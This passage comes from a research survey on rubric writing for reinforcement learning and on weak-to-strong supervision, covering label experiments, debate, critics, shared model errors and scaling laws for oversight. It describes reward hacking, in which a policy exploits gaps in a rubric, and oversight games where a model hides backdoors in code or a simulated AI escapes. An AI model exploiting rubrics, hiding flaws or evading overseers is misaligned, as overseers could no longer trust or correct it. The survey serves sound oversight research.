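The trained small model scored 1.7 points higher than Kimi, but that is not much more than the variation between runs, so it may not be better. Even matching a leading model is impressive for one with 4 billion parameters. The comparison wasn't equal, though, because the small model learned from hundreds of thousands of program checks and Kimi wrote its criteria without any. Kimi might well move ahead again if it were trained the same way.

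In the last row, rewarding spread as well as correct ranking lowered performance by 9 points. This matters for other methods because a criterion that spreads scores widely can look useful even if it scores the failures highest. DR Tulu also ranks its criteria by how much they spread scores, but it compares answers to the same question, where spread may be more informative than in a game with jobs of varying difficulty. Unlike spread, Rubricon's edge has a direction, but it depends on which model is stronger rather than on which answer is right.

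Outcomes can mislead the writer, because an attempt can succeed by luck and the writer may then reward something that didn't contribute to the success. If all attempts at a job succeed or all fail, there are no pairs of successful and failed attempts to learn from. Someone or something must also recognize success. In a second game, where no program could check the separate jobs, Lyu and colleagues used a language model's verdicts instead. Training on these verdicts raised the success rate from 51.1% to 60.3%, but the writer would also have learned any consistent mistakes in them. Both games are artificial, and neither shows how well the method would work in a field like medicine, where success may take years to become apparent.

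### New knowledge or better use of old

A writer can use searches, source texts, outcomes and experts' rubrics to learn things it could not have worked out alone. However, the gains in *RubricRAG* seem to come more from the format of the experts' rubrics than from their medical content. Comparing answers mainly helps a writer use what it already knows, unless a better-informed model wrote some of them.

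Methods that add knowledge don't necessarily help more than those that don't. Huang and colleagues gave the writer the correct answer with almost no measurable gain, while Rubricon's reviewer found useful criteria with little or no new information. This fits the earlier comparisons with expert rubrics, where models often had the relevant knowledge but left it out. Looking again at a bad answer may help a writer with that problem more than searching for information.

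The bicarbonate dose is different because the writer can't work out by reflection a number it never learned. A search would find several numbers. If the writer copied the first one, the rubric would look authoritative but fail answers that follow another source. It would be safer to accept any dose within the published ranges and require the answer to explain its choice, but deciding which ranges to trust still takes medical knowledge. Records of patients treated with different doses could help settle the question, if doctors had kept them and the patients were similar enough to compare.

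## What studies of weak supervisors show

A rubric writer that never learns the right dose might still manage if the policy already knows it, because training would then only need to get the policy to use that knowledge. Researchers have studied this possibility since 2023 by having weak models supervise stronger ones, mostly through labels instead of criteria. A label gives only a verdict on one example, such as "answer B is better".

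### Students that outdo their teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model as a stand-in for the people. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels for a task. This weak supervisor then labels new examples, making some mistakes.
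2. Train a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, or what the larger model can do with good supervision.

The main measure is how much of the gap between supervisor and ceiling the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student gets 75%:

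(75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5

A student no better than its supervisor recovers 0, and one that reaches the ceiling recovers 1.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The first was answering yes-or-no language questions from 22 datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense. The second was finding the best first move in a chess puzzle. The third was reward modeling, which means predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred.

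| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the gap was small |
| Reward modeling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but they did worst at reward modeling, the task closest to grading answers with a rubric. Some fixes helped, though no method worked well on all three tasks. One fix rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%.

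The students may have succeeded because they already had the knowledge, and the labels only showed them which task to do. In an experiment with photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that got 56.6% right. The student had learned from images without seeing any labels. After training on AlexNet's labels, the student got 64.2% right, which recovered 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling of 74.9%. The student could apparently already tell many of the objects apart and needed the labels mainly to learn what to call them.

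The other explanation concerns the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor marks doses as safe or unsafe, and a random 20% of its labels are wrong. About 80% of the labels are still right for any kind of case the student can recognize, so the student's best prediction is always the correct one, and with enough examples it could approach 100% accuracy. A second supervisor is also 80% accurate, but all its mistakes involve children, whom it treats as small adults. A student that fits these labels well will learn to make the same mistake.

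Burns and colleagues tested both situations on science questions. Students trained on labels with random errors became much more accurate than the labels, but when the errors followed a pattern that the students could reproduce exactly, they improved very little on their supervisors. In an extreme version on the language tasks, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to every question, so the student only had to copy it. The share recovered fell from about 20% to almost nothing, or from about 80% to 5% with the confidence method.

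The errors of real weak models are somewhere in between. Larger students copied fewer of them than smaller students. But when the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the labels once, so training on more labels can lower accuracy. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large training studies in which adding teacher-labeled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for a simplified model that the student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by the supervisor's bias.

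### Newer results with labels

Later studies confirm the effect, but they also show how much the supervisors know. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. Before training, the students averaged 75.1%. Their supervisors were smaller but averaged 79.2% because they had already trained on the task. After training on the supervisors' labels, the students reached 82.5%, against a ceiling of 86.3%. They recovered about 46% of the gap between the supervisors' average and the ceiling.

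The trained students correctly answered 72% of the questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong, and 42% of the questions that only the supervisor got right. So the students drew mostly on their own knowledge but also learned some from the supervisor. The supervisor was a small specialist, and a rubric writer that has never learned about bicarbonate has less knowledge to pass on.

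Wen, Qiu and colleagues report much larger gains in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods for predicting which chat answers people prefer, and recovered at best 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five days. One of their methods, which recovered 93%, treats a label as more reliable when it agrees with a pattern inside the student that seems to track the truth. It then trains the student to make the same choice when the two answers swap places.

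The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a score based on those labels, so the correct answers still guided their search for methods. The best method also worked for checking mathematics and code, but another worked only for mathematics. When the researchers tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production systems, accuracy improved by half a point, which could be noise.

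Students also do worse on material unlike their training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that on such material, students often became less accurate than their weak supervisors. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one set of human preferences and tested them on other sets of the same broad kind. One student beat its supervisor by 1.5 points on the dataset it was trained on, but by only 0.5 on another. Another student, trained with a method designed to preserve its earlier knowledge, still scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on a new dataset.

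Le and colleagues also report a student that recovered 1,537.5% of the gap. This can happen when the supervisor is almost as accurate as the ceiling. For example, if the supervisor scores 80.0% and the ceiling is 80.1%, a student that scores 81.5% has recovered 1,500% of the gap. A high percentage therefore means little without the accuracies of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling.

### Why criteria are different from labels

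A student trained on labels is free to work out the reason for each verdict. If a weak supervisor prefers the safer of two doses but can't say why, a student with more medical knowledge may find the right reason and apply it to new patients. A criterion such as "mentions hydration" gives the reason in advance, so the policy is rewarded for mentioning hydration whether or not it matters for this patient. A criterion such as "is medically accurate" leaves the policy about as free as a label does, but the judge then needs the medical knowledge to apply it.

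In these experiments, the supervisor labels a fixed set of examples, so a fault that appears in 2% of them stays at 2%. But in reinforcement learning on criteria, a fault that raises the score can spread through the policy's answers. If it starts in 2% of answers and its odds double every 50 steps, more than half of the answers will have it after 300 steps.

Shan and Shao describe reward hacking as overfitting to a brittle rubric. This resembles a student overfitting to weak labels, except that a student that copies its supervisor perfectly still has the supervisor's accuracy, while a policy that exploits a rubric has no such floor. For example, the small model trained on RubricHub's medical criteria wrote less appropriate answers after training than before. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately their reward models predicted preferences, but did not test whether those models would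 stay accurate if a policy trained against them.

Some reinforcement learning experiments with weak supervision have worked. In *SwS* (2025), a math model wrote reference answers for a student model that generally outperformed it, and the student still improved. This is encouraging because a reference answer in mathematics is much like a single criterion that states a fact. But the method first removed problems on which the two models consistently disagreed, which excluded many wrong references along with any correct ones that the student could never have reached itself. The student therefore probably became more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve.

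*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that the model being trained needs relevant knowledge from the start. Qwen models, which had strong earlier training in mathematics and science, improved in those subjects but not on graph problems. Llama models failed in all three areas. In mathematics, Llama's reward rose quickly, but many of its correct answers were memorized, and the reasoning it wrote did not support them.

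### The missing experiment

Very few experiments have a weaker model write criteria for a stronger one. The weakest model that Gunjal and colleagues tested as a writer was as large as the policy. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model writes criteria for a 7-billion-parameter policy. But the writer is newer and has extra training in writing rubrics, so it may be the more capable of the two.

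*Writer-R1* (2026) comes closer to answering the question. Criteria from a model with 4 billion parameters helped much larger models revise their writing, and worked as well as human-written criteria or better. This is good evidence that a small model can produce useful guidance for a larger one. But the small model had learned from a collection of rubrics, the larger models only revised their answers, and good writing depends less on specialist facts than medicine does.

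In one of the methods that Le and colleagues compared, the strong model writes explanations based on principles, and the weak model chooses the final label. In one case, a student trained this way beat its supervisor by 10 and 6 points on two unfamiliar datasets, but scored almost 16 points below it on the dataset it had trained on. The principles may have made the labels less specific to one group of annotators, which would help on other datasets but hurt on the one those annotators labeled.

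A direct test could copy the design of Burns and colleagues. One copy of a strong policy would train on a weak model's medical criteria and another on physicians' criteria. Physicians would then grade answers from both copies and from the weak model. The share of the gap between the weak model and the copy trained on physicians' criteria that the other copy closes would measure how far the weak model's criteria can take a policy beyond the weak model itself. The same weak judge should score both copies during training, because a strong judge could supply knowledge that the criteria lack.

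### Debate as a source of knowledge

A weak supervisor can also ask stronger models for help. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Ideally, each debater exposes the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to follow the argument.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could read the stories, and a program checked whether their quotations were real. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The table shows how often, in percent, judges chose the correct answer from two options.

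| Help for the judge | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 60 |
| One adviser | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. A persuasive adviser can convince a judge of a wrong answer, but a debater who tries this faces an equally persuasive opponent whose answer the text supports.

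The answers to these questions are in the story, and the judge can trust the quotations. Published bicarbonate doses conflict, however, so two debaters could both quote real sources without helping the judge decide which dose is right.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, debate also beat the judge answering alone, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. The benefit was small or absent when the debaters had no extra information and were only more capable than the judge. In that case, GPT-3.5 gained a little as a judge, Gemini Pro 1.0 did not clearly gain, and Gemma did better without the debate.

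This is discouraging for rubric writers, who can usually see everything the policy sees and lack only the expertise. A more hopeful result came when the stronger model could choose which answer to defend. A judge who heard only from that model was equally convinced by right and wrong answers, but was much better at noticing a wrong choice when the model also faced an opponent.

Results with newer models are also mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions requiring expertise about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped the human judges, in experiments with 507 people in total. In one comparison of model judges, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance. The title's claim about models is therefore a little too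 strong, but a developer can't assume that debate will help a particular model.

Some judges may do better if the stronger models cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a consensus. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. A consensus may be easier for a weak judge to check than two sophisticated arguments, but if both models agree on something false, there is no disagreement to signal the error.

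### What a critic could add to a rubric

A full debate may not be necessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed an answer, a second copy of it acted as a critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. The tasks were programming problems and abstract grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The score averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. The table shows how many points the critic added compared with hearing only the proposer.

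| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to treat its objection as evidence without checking it. With only five pairs, the link between these conditions and success is a hypothesis. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit.

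The critic mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. This is especially useful in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the policy a mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds credit. But these tasks suit a critic well, because it can give an input that makes the program fail and the judge can work through that input. An objection to a treatment plan is often harder to check.

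A critic could help a rubric writer in much the same way. Suppose the writer's criteria for the bicarbonate patient are that the answer states a dose, shows the calculation and calls the acidosis severe. A critic with medical training could point out that an answer that recommends giving all 780 mEq at once would pass. The writer could then look up the risk of overcorrection and add the criterion "gives less than the full deficit in the first four hours". This one correction would apply to every answer the policy writes to that question.

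The two conditions from the debate experiment would probably apply here too. The critic has to know something the writer doesn't, and the writer has to check the critic's objection. If the writer accepts the objection without checking it, a confident but mistaken critic can add a false criterion, which then affects the policy's training on that question.

Some evidence suggests that attacking a rubric improves it. One example is the search for missed defects in *Rubricon*, though the critic there knew little that the writer didn't. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 chat requests. The rubrics from *RubricArmor*, their adversarial method, gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. These were ordinary chat requests, so the result is weak evidence about cases where the rubric writer lacks expertise.

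Critics can also be weaker than the model they criticize. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model comment on a larger model's answer before the larger model revised it. The critic only had to suggest a useful direction, such as checking a missing condition. On competition mathematics, a critic that solved 40% of the problems raised the larger model's accuracy from 72% to 75%, or two more problems out of 60. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions.

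Much of that last gain may come from the act of revising rather than from the critique's content. Jin and colleagues also tried critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. When the model had 16 attempts at each instruction, it succeeded at least once on 88% of them with these critiques, compared with 91% with ordinary critiques and 78% with no critique or revision. On the science questions, the misleading critiques eliminated the entire gain. For training, Jin and colleagues kept only critiques that led to a correct answer, which requires someone to know the answer.

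### When supervisor and student share mistakes

If the policy is stronger than the rubric writer, the best-informed critic may be another copy of the policy. The copy will have knowledge that the writer lacks, but it will also tend to make the same mistakes as the policy. Two models that are each 80% accurate will both be wrong on 4% of questions if their errors are independent, but on 20% if they make the same errors, in which case neither can correct the other.

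Goel and colleagues developed a measure of this overlap from a simpler one called error consistency:

consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. For two independent models with 80% accuracy, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the observed agreement is 0.84, the consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

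The study found that model judges favor models that are similar to them by this measure. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges showed this preference after controlling for accuracy. This fits the idea that a judge finds a similar model's mistakes plausible.

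Students also gained less from weak labels when they and their supervisors made similar mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Differences in knowledge between the models therefore seem to help, though less than they first appear to.

It may also be getting harder to find a supervisor that makes different mistakes from the model it supervises. Among 130 open models, the more accurate ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. These models dated from 2024 or earlier and were answering multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not hold for current models writing rubrics. If it does, having one leading model check a rubric written by another would provide less independent scrutiny than it appears to.

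### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight success depends on the difference in ability. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop a stronger opponent from getting away with something. As in chess, they gave each player an Elo rating, which predicts the chance of winning:

overseer's chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent − overseer) / 400))

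An overseer has a 50% chance of success against an opponent with the same rating, and a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, against one rated 400 points higher. A model's rating in a game can differ greatly from its general rating, which Engels and colleagues took from a public ranking of chatbots. They fitted a curve for each game to connect the two, then estimated the overseer's chance of success against a model whose general rating was 400 points higher.

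| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of success, all three succeed only 51% of the time. The estimates fall further for stronger systems.

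Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge who guessed between two answers would be right about half the time. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge, because each faced an equally capable opponent.

The opponents in these games were trying to win, whereas a policy in training need not intend to fool anyone. Reinforcement learning can still lead it to exploit gaps in a rubric, and a fixed list of criteria leaves those gaps open. A critic that keeps adding criteria during training, as GPT-4.1 did in *DR Tulu*, could close them, as long as it identifies what has gone wrong.
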